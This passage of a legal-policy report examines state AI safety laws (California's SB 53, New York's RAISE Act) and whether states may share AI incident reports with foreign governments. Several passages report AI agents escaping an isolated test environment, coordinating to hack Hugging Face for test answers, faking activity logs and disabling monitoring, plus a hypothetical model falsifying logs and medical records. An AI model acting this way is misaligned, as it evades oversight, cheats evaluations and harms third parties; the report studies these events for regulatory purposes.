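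Zschernig v. Miller (1968) is the broadest of these rulings. An Oregon law let people abroad inherit from an Oregonian only if their country gave Americans similar rights and would not confiscate the money. To apply it, Oregon judges had to assess the conduct of communist governments. The Supreme Court ruled for a group of East German heirs because the law could disrupt US foreign relations, even though the federal government had not argued that the law unduly interfered with its diplomacy.

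Crosby v. National Foreign Trade Council (2000) concerned a Massachusetts law that kept state agencies from buying from companies that did business with Burma. Three months after the law came into force, Congress passed its own sanctions and gave the president discretion to adjust them. The Supreme Court struck down the Massachusetts law as an obstacle to Congress's plan. The Court had specific evidence of harm, since allies had protested, and Japan and the European Union had filed complaints at the World Trade Organization.

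American Insurance Association v. Garamendi (2003) may be the most instructive of the three for AI, because it concerned a law that required companies to disclose information. California had ordered insurers to publish details of policies sold in Europe around the time of the Holocaust, so that survivors and heirs could make claims. But the president had negotiated agreements with European governments that relied on voluntary settlement through an international commission. The Supreme Court held, by five votes to four, that California's law conflicted with that policy. A state can therefore lose the power to demand information from companies doing business there if the president has arranged with other governments to obtain it another way.

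Federal lawyers first argued that the link between California's and Quebec's carbon markets conflicted with a 1987 climate statute, the 1992 UN climate convention and Trump's decision to leave the Paris Agreement in search of a better deal. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California rejected all three arguments in *United States of America v. State of California* (2020). It found that the statute set only general aims and that the link served the convention's purposes. It also held that Trump's intention to negotiate a better deal was not yet a policy, and that a conflict requires something definite, such as a treaty, a statute or an express policy of the executive branch.

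The claim that California had entered the field of foreign affairs came closer to succeeding. The test used by the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, required the government to show that the program did not address a traditional state responsibility and that it intruded on federal power. The court agreed with the government on the first point. Regulating pollution in California is a traditional state responsibility, but the legislature had written that it wanted to encourage other countries to act, and the state had created an international carbon market. The court refused to consider the governors' speeches, which it regarded as political hyperbole. A legislature that wants its AI law to survive a similar challenge would do well to describe the benefits to its own residents in the statute and keep claims of world leadership to speeches.

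California won on the second point because the federal government brought no evidence. Federal lawyers said that other countries might choose to negotiate with California instead of Washington. The court called that a distinct possibility but found no sign that it had happened or would. No ally had complained, and as recently as 2014 the federal government had described California's program as complementary to its own policies. Congress had not given the president any special authority over the subject, as it had with Burma. And an agreement with one province did not restrict the president's bargaining power the way a ban on doing business with a whole country did.

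The ruling establishes that the federal government failed to prove harm in this case, not that states may conduct climate diplomacy. Another court could reach a different result with better evidence. Even California accepted that a future treaty could displace its program.

### The case since 2020

The federal government appealed, but Joe Biden became president before the appeals court ruled. The two sides agreed to end the case in April 2021, according to The Climate Litigation Database's *United States v. California*, and the Ninth Circuit dismissed the appeal in a one-page order, *United States of America v. State of California* (2021). Other courts may find the two 2020 rulings persuasive but do not have to follow them.

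In its July ruling, the court relied partly on the link's consistency with the 1992 climate convention, which the United States has since decided to leave. A future court could no longer cite that treaty as evidence that California and the federal government share a goal. But leaving a treaty does not by itself create a federal policy that California's could conflict with. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), a business lobby, argued in a challenge to a New York climate law that the withdrawal makes no difference, because foreign affairs preemption comes from the Constitution.

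The federal judge in that New York case took a stricter view of state power than the Californian court. The law would have charged fossil fuel companies $75 billion over 25 years for the costs of climate change. Chief Judge Brenda Sannes struck it down on 31 August 2026, mainly because the federal Clean Air Act displaced it (CT Mirror, 2026). She also held that the foreign affairs doctrine would separately bar any demand for money from foreign producers because, as the law firm Holland & Knight (2026) summarises it, such demands intrude into an area of uniquely federal concern. According to Sidley's *Federal Court Strikes Down New York’s Climate Change Superfund Act* (2026), her reasoning followed an appeals court's earlier warning that imposing liability for conduct abroad could endanger American foreign policy.

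New York wanted to bill foreign companies that had not agreed to pay, whereas Quebec chose to link its market with California's. Likewise, a state would probably be more exposed to legal challenge if it penalised a Chinese AI developer for its conduct in China than if it exchanged information with a willing government.

It is unclear how much force the broader doctrine still has. Transnational Litigation Blog's *Cert Grant in Climate Case* (2026) calls foreign affairs preemption "controversial and mostly moribund", and Bradley thinks the Supreme Court has become more sceptical of preemption without a conflicting federal law. The Court could address the doctrine in Suncor v. Boulder County, in which local governments in Colorado are suing oil companies over climate damage. The companies raised foreign affairs in their petition, but neither of the questions the Court agreed to decide mentions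 the issue directly, according to JD Supra's *Supreme Court Grants Certiorari in Boulder Climate Case*. The National Association of Counties listed the argument for 5 October 2026, and a decision is expected by mid-2027.

### Hundreds of agreements, few approvals

US states have been making agreements with foreign governments for decades, mostly without seeking approval. Ryan Scoville, a law professor at Marquette University, sent more than 650 records requests to state agencies and obtained over 1,200 commitments, most of them previously unpublished, according to HeinOnline's *U.S. State Commitments with Foreign Governments*. Some are legally binding and others only political, and they cover subjects from trade to environmental protection. The collection lists 115 with China, 94 with Canada, 25 with Britain and 17 with Australia. The true total is probably higher, since no law requires states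 to report their agreements to Congress.

Bradley counts only about a dozen state agreements with foreign governments that Congress has acted on since 1870, when it approved a bridge over the Niagara River between New York and Canada. The others concerned bridges, highways, firefighting and emergency management. He also reports that about a quarter of the agreements in an earlier study by Scoville used binding language such as "shall", so states cannot explain the lack of approvals simply by calling their agreements non-binding.

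The executive branch used to object to states making foreign agreements without the consent of Congress. In 1909 the attorney general advised that Minnesota needed that consent to make an agreement about a dam on the Canadian border. By 2001 the State Department was much less strict. When a senator from North Dakota complained about a memorandum between Missouri and Manitoba on water transfers, the department's legal adviser replied months later that the Constitution does not specifically give the executive branch the job of enforcing the Compact Clause.

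This long practice helps the states, because a court would hesitate to invalidate hundreds of agreements at once. But Bradley suspects that the federal government has stayed passive because the agreements have caused it no serious trouble abroad. If so, its passivity is weak evidence of how it would react to an agreement that did cause such trouble, and an agreement about the safety of the country's most valuable technology might well be the first to do so.

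### How the tests would apply to AI

It is settled that states may not make treaties, that valid federal law overrides state law, that some agreements between states do not need the consent of Congress, and that a foreign policy expressed in a president's agreements with other governments can displace a state law, as it did in Garamendi. It is not settled whether the lenient compact test covers foreign agreements, or how far a state may enter foreign affairs when no federal policy conflicts. None of the cases above involved AI, so applying them to the following three agreements requires inference.

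#### A non-binding memorandum on research

Suppose California and Australia sign a memorandum agreeing to hold workshops on testing AI models, host each other's researchers and compare published methods. Neither promises money or results, and either can stop at any time. The memorandum is very unlikely to be a treaty or a compact. It creates no joint regulator, and it gives California no new power, because the state can already fund research and invite visitors without Australia's agreement.

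A foreign affairs challenge would also be weak. The president might dislike the memorandum, as Trump disliked California's climate memorandum with the United Kingdom, but under the July 2020 ruling the federal government would have to show that the memorandum had impaired its dealings with other countries. Hundreds of existing agreements resemble the memorandum, and the closest are California's AI memoranda with Denmark and the United Kingdom.

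The limits on a state agreement could depend on the partner. A memorandum with a Chinese province on training advanced models would invite federal objections that one with Australia would not, and federal export controls might prohibit some of the work with the province.

#### An exchange of confidential incident reports

Suppose that California and the British government agree to exchange the reports of serious AI incidents they receive from developers, and to keep those reports secret. This would be far more useful to a foreign government than a workshop, since it could learn that a model had broken into computer systems before the same thing happened at home.

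California can share a developer's confidential report only if its own statutes allow it, and a memorandum cannot authorize the sharing.

The Compact Clause would probably not prevent California from sharing company reports with another government. Requiring reports from companies in California is an ordinary use of state power, and the agreement with Quebec has a confidentiality clause that would remain in force after the agreement ended. The safest version would let each government decide case by case what to send. A strict duty to exchange every report, with no right to withdraw, would look more like a compact. If the parties wanted such a duty, they could ask Congress for consent, and its past approvals of emergency management agreements offer a modest precedent.

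Foreign affairs preemption is a more serious threat. California would say that it wants early warning for its own residents, which is a traditional state concern. A court might find, as in the Quebec case, that sending reports abroad goes beyond that concern. The outcome would then depend on evidence of harm, where the federal government would have a stronger case than it had on carbon. It could argue that a report reveals a weakness in a model used by the armed forces, or that a leak in London had damaged an investigation. Judges tend to take such national security arguments seriously.

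The incident channel that Washington has announced with Beijing could also matter. It is still an unfinished plan, like Trump's search for a better climate deal, which the court did not treat as a policy. But if the United States signed agreements under which only federal agencies exchange information about AI incidents, California would be in much the same position as it was in *Garamendi*. An exchange between California and Britain would probably survive at first, but the president could later make it unlawful by signing a conflicting agreement.

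#### Mutual recognition of compliance

The strongest of the three would copy the carbon market. California and the European Union would each accept a developer's compliance with some of the other's safety rules as compliance with its own. A company could then write one safety plan instead of two, and each government would rely on the other to check it.

The Quebec case suggests how California could design an AI agreement with the EU. California would pass a regulation that recognises the EU's rules, find that they are at least as strict as its own, and keep the right to reverse that decision. The EU would do the same under its own law, and any joint body would handle only paperwork. A court that followed the March 2020 ruling would probably find no compact. If instead a joint committee could decide which companies had complied, or neither side could withdraw without the other's consent, the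 agreement would have most of the features that the Supreme Court associates with a compact, and California would need Congress's consent.

Even the careful version would probably exceed traditional state responsibility, because it would create a shared system of regulation across an international border. The federal government could also find evidence of intrusion more easily than in 2020. For example, if American trade negotiators were pressing Brussels to relax its AI rules, they could testify that California's endorsement had weakened their bargaining position. An official complaint from another government would further strengthen the federal case, as it did in Crosby.

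To recognise foreign rules, California also has to judge whether a foreign government enforces them properly, a problem that hardly arose with Quebec. That is uncomfortably close to what Oregon's judges did in Zschernig, especially if the state accepted Britain's assurances and rejected China's. California could reduce the risk by applying the same published technical criteria to all countries and not assessing their political systems, though no court has said that this would be enough.

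## California's frontier AI transparency law

California's Senate Bill 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has required developers to report serious incidents to a state office since 1 January 2026. Any incident reports that California might exchange with a foreign government would be filed under this law. When Governor Newsom signed it in September 2025, he called it a blueprint for other states and spoke of shaping AI policy "beyond our borders", as quoted in the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. Foreign officials can read much of what the law makes companies publish. They would probably value the incident reports more, but those are confidential, and the law does not expressly permit the state office to send them abroad.

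### From SB 1047 to SB 53

State Senator Scott Wiener's first attempt at a frontier AI law, SB 1047, passed the legislature in 2024. According to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, it would have required developers to determine whether their models could cause mass deaths or cripple public infrastructure, hire outside auditors every year and be able to shut their models down. Eight Californian members of Congress wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that the dangers were hypothetical. He vetoed the bill that September, objecting that it singled out the largest models and could give the public a false sense of security.

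Newsom then asked a group of experts for advice. Their June 2025 report recommended what they called "trust but verify". Companies would design their own safety practices, because they have most of the technical knowledge, but they would have to disclose enough for others to check those practices. In July, Wiener expanded SB 53 to follow this advice, as *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure* announced.

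The bill became weaker before it reached the governor. A version from that summer still required annual third-party audits, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, but the final law does not. Winshell (2025), in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, attributes the weakening to lobbying by the technology industry. In a later analysis, the committee described the bill as "very light-touch" and much narrower than SB 1047.

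### Who must comply, and with what

SB 53 applies to frontier developers, meaning anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 computing operations. An operation is a single calculation, such as one multiplication, and the total includes any later fine-tuning. Shen and Lim's *Landmark laws for AI transparency* plots well-known models against this threshold using estimates from the research group Epoch AI, which put Grok 4 above it and Claude 3.5 Sonnet below. A frontier developer counts as large, and has more duties, if it and its affiliates had revenues of more than $500 million in the previous calendar year.

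These thresholds exclude universities and most start-ups. The California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025) acknowledges in its findings that smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose catastrophic risks that require further legislation.

A large developer must publish a framework that explains how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risk. It has to cover, among other things, how the company decides whether to release a model or use it extensively in-house, how it protects the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft, and whether it uses outside assessors. Catastrophic risk means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must do this in one of three ways:

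- by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- by carrying out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- by evading the control of its developer or user.

The law firm Mayer Brown (2025) notes that the definition excludes information already publicly available in similar form, lawful federal government activity, and harm to which the model did not materially contribute.

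The law requires each company to write its own safety framework and follow it, but does not set how safe a model must be. The company must review the framework every year and, if it makes a material change, publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. A company can therefore withdraw a commitment as long as it does so publicly.

Every frontier developer must also publish a transparency report when it releases a new or substantially modified model. A smaller company's report mostly contains basic information, such as the model's intended uses and restrictions. A large company must also summarize its catastrophic risk assessments and explain how much outside evaluators were involved. The law prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith.

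Four kinds of event count as critical safety incidents, which developers must report to the state:

- someone gains access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and death or bodily injury results;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- a developer loses control of a model, and death or bodily injury results;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit such behaviour, and in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

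Only the last of these, the deception category, can apply before anyone has come to harm.

A developer must report an incident to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) within 15 days of discovering it. If the developer discovers an imminent risk of death or serious injury, it must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The reporting duty applies to every frontier developer, as Mayer Brown explains, but the statute's penalties apply only to large ones, so smaller developers risk little by not reporting.

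SB 53 also protects whistleblowers, but only employees whose job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A company may not punish them for telling the attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible colleague about a specific and substantial danger, and large companies must provide an anonymous internal channel. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) criticises late amendments for narrowing the protection. An engineer on a product team who came across falsified test results would have to rely on California's general whistleblower laws. An employee who took the same evidence to a regulator in Copenhagen would get no protection from SB 53, because it does not list foreign authorities as recipients.

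A large developer faces penalties if it fails to publish a required document, fails to report an incident, makes a prohibited statement or breaks its own framework. The penalty for each violation depends on its severity and cannot exceed $1 million, and only the attorney general can enforce it (McGuireWoods, 2025).

### What foreign governments can read

Companies must publish their frameworks and transparency reports on their websites, so foreign officials have the same access to them as Californians. Companies may redact trade secrets and details that would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but they must describe what kind of material they redacted and why, as far as those concerns allow.

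Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, the page that introduces the state's reporting portal, states that the major developers were already publishing frameworks voluntarily, though not all gave consistent or sufficient information. The law mainly changes this by requiring large developers to publish a framework and making them liable to fines if they break it. A foreign ministry that reads a company's promise about biological weapons at least knows that an American official can enforce it.

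Three kinds of documents are exempt from California's public records law, so a foreign official or journalist cannot obtain them by filing a request. They are the incident reports, the reports that whistleblowers make under the act, and large developers' summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. Developers must send these summaries to Cal OES every three months or on another reasonable schedule.

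The internal-use summaries would be especially valuable abroad because they cover models that may never have entered a foreign market. But the law requires Cal OES to limit access to the summaries to staff with a specific need to know.

Section 22757.13 of California's Business and Professions Code, as reproduced by the legal database Counsel Stack, allows the attorney general and Cal OES to share incident reports with the legislature, the governor, the federal government and appropriate state agencies. It neither lists foreign governments nor expressly forbids sharing reports with them. A court would probably read such a specific list as complete, and an official who sent a report to a foreign government would have no clear authority to do so.

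The remaining option is for California to give a report to a federal agency, which could warn Denmark if federal law and policy permitted. A foreign government that turned to California because the federal government would not cooperate would then still depend on the federal government.

The section could make California more dependent on Washington in another way. Cal OES may designate a federal reporting rule as equivalent to the state's if it is at least as strict. Developers can then choose to follow the federal rule, which need not require them to send reports to California. If Cal OES did this, the state might stop receiving some of the information that makes it an attractive partner.

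Foreign officials can more easily send information to California than get it from the state. Cal OES accepts confidential incident reports from members of the public as well as from companies, and nothing in the statute limits this to Californians. A Danish official who discovered that an American model had broken into a government database could therefore report it to Cal OES. The agency must review reports from developers, but it can choose whether to review those from the public.

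### An incident that also concerns Denmark

Suppose staff at a large Californian developer use a model for research, and hospitals in Denmark use it for administrative work. On 1 March 2027 the company discovers that the model has been falsifying its activity logs to avoid the company's monitoring. Nobody was testing the model for deception at the time, and what it concealed shows a materially increased risk of a catastrophic cyberattack. The event falls into the deception category, so the company has to report it even though no one has been hurt.

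| Date | What California learns | What the public learns | What Danish authorities learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 March 2027: discovery | Nothing yet | Nothing | Nothing |
| 16 March: 15-day deadline | The date, why the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved internal use | Nothing | Nothing from California |
| By June, on a three-month schedule | A summary of any new assessment of risk from internal use | Nothing | Nothing from California |
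| 10 May: the company releases a substantially modified version | The published transparency report | A summary of the company's risk assessments, which may or may not mention the incident | The same as the public |
| From January 2028: annual state report | The full reports it already holds | Anonymised, combined information about incidents | The same as the public |

The Danish authorities could therefore wait ten months to learn that a developer had reported such an incident, and even then might not know that it involved a model in their own hospitals. The annual report goes to the governor and the legislature, and Cal OES has to leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets, a developer's cybersecurity, public safety or national security. That is likely to exclude the details that would help a Danish hospital protect itself.

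California's SB 53 allows the company to warn Denmark on 1 March but doesn't require it to. The company's contracts with the hospitals or EU rules on serious incidents might require the warning.

The outcome could be different if lives were in danger. Suppose the company discovers on 5 March that the model has been altering patients' medication records. It then has until 6 March to notify an authority appropriate to the incident. The statute does not require this authority to be Californian, or even American. If the patients are in Aarhus, the Danish police may well be the most sensible choice. This is the only provision under which a foreign authority might receive a direct warning, but a company could also satisfy it by notifying a US agency, and no court has interpreted the wording.

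The June 2026 breach of the Australian government portal went worse for the foreign government than this imagined incident. The portal held data from Medicare, the country's public health insurance system, although OpenAI's agents did not reach individuals' medical records. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said officials were not told until almost three months later (quoted in Smalley and Greig 2026, *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization*). OpenAI admitted that it should have contacted the government sooner once it knew of the breach.

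Being on Cal OES's mailing list might not have helped a foreign government much. *OpenAI's agent hacked Australia's Medicare website* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI did not know about the intrusion for months. The 15-day reporting period starts only when a developer discovers an incident. It is also unclear whether the breach was reportable. There is no sign that it injured anyone or caused damage on the scale of a catastrophe, so it would have qualified only if the agents had also deceived OpenAI in a sufficiently dangerous way.

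### The record since January 2026

SB 53 has changed what companies publish, but its reporting system has not yet produced a publicly known result. In December 2025, Anthropic released a framework written for the law. OpenAI has also published commitments, and the two public allegations against it concern whether it kept them. The statute does not create an official list of the companies it covers, so outsiders have to work out which ones should have a framework and whether any lack one.

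There is no public count of incident reports. Cal OES's page gives no figures, and the first annual report is not due until 2027, so foreign governments cannot tell how many reports California has received in 2026, or whether it has received any.

#### The Hugging Face attack

The law's hardest test so far came in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating escaped from an isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, to look for the answers to a cybersecurity test. About 1,200 agents found a message board where they could communicate, and 700 of them joined the attack, according to Mission Local's account of an investigation by the research organisation METR. Hugging Face stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI linked the intrusion to its own testing, according to the public broadcaster KQED.

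At a legislative hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of Cal OES said that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. LawAI, a legal research institute, agrees that three of the four incident categories did not apply. It thinks the deception category might have applied, but doubts that the breach met all of that category's conditions.

The case for reporting the incident is stronger than Snow's answer implies. METR reported in late August, after Snow had testified, that the agents had faked parts of their activity logs, which looks very much like deceiving a developer to defeat its monitoring. The law's exception for tests covers only those designed to elicit deception, and OpenAI had designed this one to measure hacking. The remaining condition, a materially increased catastrophic risk, is vague enough to argue either way. Cal OES nevertheless kept to its general position,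 telling Mission Local that the law "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable".

Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar breakouts soon afterwards. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that none of these events triggered the law. In October OpenAI disclosed that agents in use inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring, which sounds closer to the deception category. If OpenAI also filed a report with California, that report is confidential.

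Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said at the August hearing that it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53. She was better placed to find out than most foreign governments, because the law permits Cal OES to send incident reports to the legislature.

#### Alleged violations and the attorney general's lawsuit

The first allegation concerned GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model that OpenAI released in February 2026. OpenAI rated the model as high-risk under its own framework but argued that the framework's safeguards did not apply in the way critics thought, according to Intelligibberish's blog post *OpenAI May Have Violated California's New AI Safety Law* (2026). In September, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, said OpenAI had released its Astra models without publishing promised risk assessments, including one on loss of control, as Forlini (2026)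 reports in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*. There is no record of a finding by the attorney general on either allegation, or of any penalty under SB 53.

The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex shows a problem with letting companies write their own rules. The more precisely a company describes its safeguards, the easier it is to prove that it didn't follow them. A lawyer might therefore advise the company to promise less or to use vaguer language.

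Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack on 16 November 2026. He alleges that the company misled the public about its safeguards and that its conduct is a public nuisance. According to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026), he wants a judge to order the company to change its practices and give up profits from the risky ones. OpenAI replied that the suit singled it out for a problem that every major laboratory has identified, and pointed to the technical and independent reports it had published.

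The front page of California Attorney General Rob Bonta's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition and nuisance laws, not SB 53. The case could still involve SB 53, because the unfair competition law lets the state sue over business practices that violate other statutes. But Bonta chose to lead with older, more general laws that allow court orders as well as fines.

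The complaint also revealed more about OpenAI's failures than SB 53's reporting system has. According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted to the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The filing also lists "foreign government databases storing sensitive health information" among the targets of similar attacks. Foreign governments could read this the day Bonta filed the complaint. But they had to wait for a lawsuit, and Bonta says OpenAI has answered his subpoenas mostly with public material and redacted messages.

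#### Proposals to strengthen the law

OpenAI, which had opposed SB 1047, asked California in August 2026 to strengthen SB 53. The company may sincerely have changed its mind after the attack. It might also gain from rules that smaller competitors would struggle to meet.

No amendment to SB 53 is on record. *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026) describes two newer laws on auditing. SB 813 creates a class of state-approved auditors that developers may hire, and AB 1405 sets up a compulsory register of AI auditors from 2029. Neither law requires developers to have an audit.

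On 18 September Newsom issued an executive order telling state agencies to speed up work on the audit laws and to recommend whether California should require independent verification, auditors based inside companies, shutdown mechanisms and wider incident reporting. Several of these ideas resemble parts of the bill he had vetoed two years earlier. The order cannot change what the statute requires companies to report. The recommendations were due on 16 November, the day Bonta sued OpenAI.

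### Can one state set a global rule?

Supporters of SB 53 have good reason to think that its influence extends beyond California. Developers usually train one model and sell versions of it around the world, and measures to protect its weights from theft are unlikely to benefit only Californians. If the law makes OpenAI or Anthropic test more carefully before a release, users in Denmark benefit even if the Danish government does nothing.

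New York and Illinois have followed California with similar laws that differ in their details (American Enterprise Institute, *Regulating the Frontier*, 2026). *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, argues that California's decisions will matter even to governments that do not copy the whole law. Many will want evidence of proper testing before they allow a model into their country, or reports when one causes serious harm there. California is trying out forms, deadlines and definitions that they could use.

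SB 53 is, though, more a worldwide disclosure rule than a worldwide safety rule. No Californian official has to approve a model, and SB 53 gives none the power to stop its release. A company whose framework accepts a danger that a foreign government considers intolerable can release the model and still comply fully with SB 53. Moses points out that nothing in Californian law sets a substantive standard that a frontier model must meet before release. The court order that Bonta is seeking could constrain OpenAI much more tightly, but he first has to win, and the order would bind only OpenAI.

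The fines are also small. The maximum for one violation is $1 million, which is about 0.2% of annual revenue for a company just above the law's $500 million threshold for large developers. For the biggest developers, it is a far smaller share. Fines for several violations could add up, and the embarrassment of a public case might harm a company more than the fine. But a developer that expects to gain billions from releasing a model first would hardly delay the release over a possible fine of that size.

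SB 53 gives California summaries and short descriptions, but no right to test a model or inspect the computers it runs on, so the state may be unable to judge what it reads. The METR investigators who examined the Hugging Face attack had access because OpenAI allowed it. They agreed not to assess the company's response and to study only 18 days of activity, although OpenAI had noticed irregularities in May. Without the power to compel more than SB 53 requires, California has little independent evidence to offer a foreign partner.

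California is trying to build its expertise, but it has to compete for experts with the companies it oversees. Bonta told Reuters that his office is setting up an AI accountability programme, according to The Standard's *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation*. One of the Carnegie authors, Michael Chen, now works at Cal OES. Another, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, has gone to Anthropic, and one of the report's advisers has joined OpenAI.

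SB 53 also does not address equally capable models from developers outside California's reach. Wiener himself has said that anyone can already download countless open models, many of them from overseas. A Danish government worried about those models would need a different partner.

The law is more durable than a governor's promise or a company's pledge because neither a new governor nor a new chief executive can cancel a statute alone. The main danger to it is that the federal administration and some members of Congress want to override state AI laws.

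The most useful amendment for a foreign government would also be one of the shortest. The legislature could add selected foreign governments to the list of those who may receive incident reports, with conditions on secrecy. It could instead require developers to warn a country directly when an incident affects systems there, which would save time and spare California from sending confidential files abroad. Either change would help more if the legislature also widened the definition of an incident. Under the present definition, Cal OES thought that even the Hugging Face attack involved nothing a company had to report. California bills usually take effect the following January, so a change passed in 2027 would apply from 2028 unless two-thirds of the legislature voted to treat it as urgent.

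## New York's RAISE Act and how state laws match foreign rules

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, takes effect on 1 January 2027. Much of its text comes from California's SB 53, including the definition of a critical safety incident. California lists the bodies that may receive incident reports, and all of them are American. New York lets its new AI office send the reports to "other governmental entities" and does not define the phrase, a difference that could matter a good deal abroad.

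### How the bill came to resemble California's

The legislature passed a much stricter bill in June 2025. It would have barred large developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", meaning at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage. Developers would also have had to hire an outside auditor every year. The maximum penalty was $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, according to the law firm Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026).

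Governor Kathy Hochul reportedly threatened to veto the bill or replace all of it with California's law, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026). She and the bill's Assembly sponsor, Alex Bores, agreed on a compromise instead. Hochul signed the original bill in December 2025, a week after Trump's order against state AI laws, according to Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* (2025). The legislature then rewrote it, and she signed the replacement on 27 March 2026. Descriptions based on the December text therefore no longer match what the law requires.

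Hochul complained in her memorandum on the first signing that the bill would "impose broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity", as quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). That explains why she wanted clearer definitions, but not really why the audits and the ban on dangerous releases were removed, since neither is especially vague. Phillips-Robins and Singer (2026), in *With the RAISE Act, New York Aligns With California on Frontier AI*, suggest that she saw California's approach as less likely to provoke the industry, which seems a more plausible explanation.

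The rewritten law also dropped the bill's whistleblower protections. Phillips-Robins and Singer think New York's general employment law may already cover whistleblowers, but *Toward a Federal Framework* (2026), from the Washington think tank the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), calls the removal a missed opportunity because such protections impose little burden and give early warning.

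### What New York added

Under the RAISE Act, a developer must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. The 72 hours start when the developer determines that an incident has happened or learns enough to reasonably believe that one has. If lives are in imminent danger, both states require the developer to warn an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

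In the earlier example of a model that falsifies its logs while Danish hospitals are using it, the company discovered the problem on 1 March 2027. New York would receive a report by 4 March, and California by 16 March.

The reports go to the new Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT) in the Department of Financial Services, which already handles cyber incident reports from the companies it supervises. Large developers pay a fee to fund the office. DIGIT can write regulations, including new reporting requirements, which California's law does not let Cal OES do. New York could therefore respond to a new kind of incident without waiting for its legislature.

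DIGIT is still very small. It got its first full-time employee in September 2026, deputy director Marc Gilman, who had run compliance at an AI security company (Spangler 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). Phillips-Robins and Singer point out that neither state's law explains how officials should analyse the reports. A short description of a model deceiving its developer is of limited use to an office if nobody there can judge how serious it is.

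Large developers must also register to develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state. The amended text of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires them to file a disclosure statement that names their main owners and three contact people. The registration portal opened on 10 November 2026, and companies have until 1 January to register, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026). DIGIT must publish a list of the companies that have filed, so foreign officials will be able to look up which developers accept that a state law covers them.

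The contacts are responsible for answering questions from DIGIT "or other governmental entities", which a foreign ministry might find useful after an incident. But the published list leaves out the contacts' names and numbers, so the ministry would have to ask DIGIT for them.

As in California, only the attorney general can seek the main penalties, and only from large developers. The maximum is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. DIGIT can charge a company $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, for failing to register, which is a small sum for the largest developers. On 17 November 2026, Attorney General Letitia James announced a unit to enforce the act (EconoTimes, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*, 2026).

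### Can New York share its reports abroad?

DIGIT may send other governmental entities incident reports and companies' summaries of the risks from models they use internally. In deciding when to do so, it can weigh the severity of the incident, any continuing danger and the need to coordinate with others. On a plain reading, "governmental entities" includes the Danish government, and nothing in the act excludes it.

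The legislature may not have meant this. The only recipient the act names is New York's attorney general. The act also says that the state's public records law does not apply to any report DIGIT passes on, which would protect a report held by another New York agency but not one held in Copenhagen. A court might conclude that the drafters were thinking of American bodies. DIGIT could reduce the uncertainty by defining the phrase in a regulation, but a regular exchange with a foreign government would still raise the foreign affairs questions from the Quebec case.

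New York is also better placed than California to keep receiving reports if the federal government creates its own reporting system. Both states can let developers follow a federal rule instead of the state's. New York requires developers that do this to send DIGIT a copy of each report when they send it to federal authorities.

### Illinois, and the lack of an alliance

Illinois enacted the third state law of this kind, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, which takes effect in 2027. Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July 2026, according to WGLT's *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026). He modelled it on California's and New York's laws and presented it as part of a state-led national framework (Dougherty (2026), in *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*).

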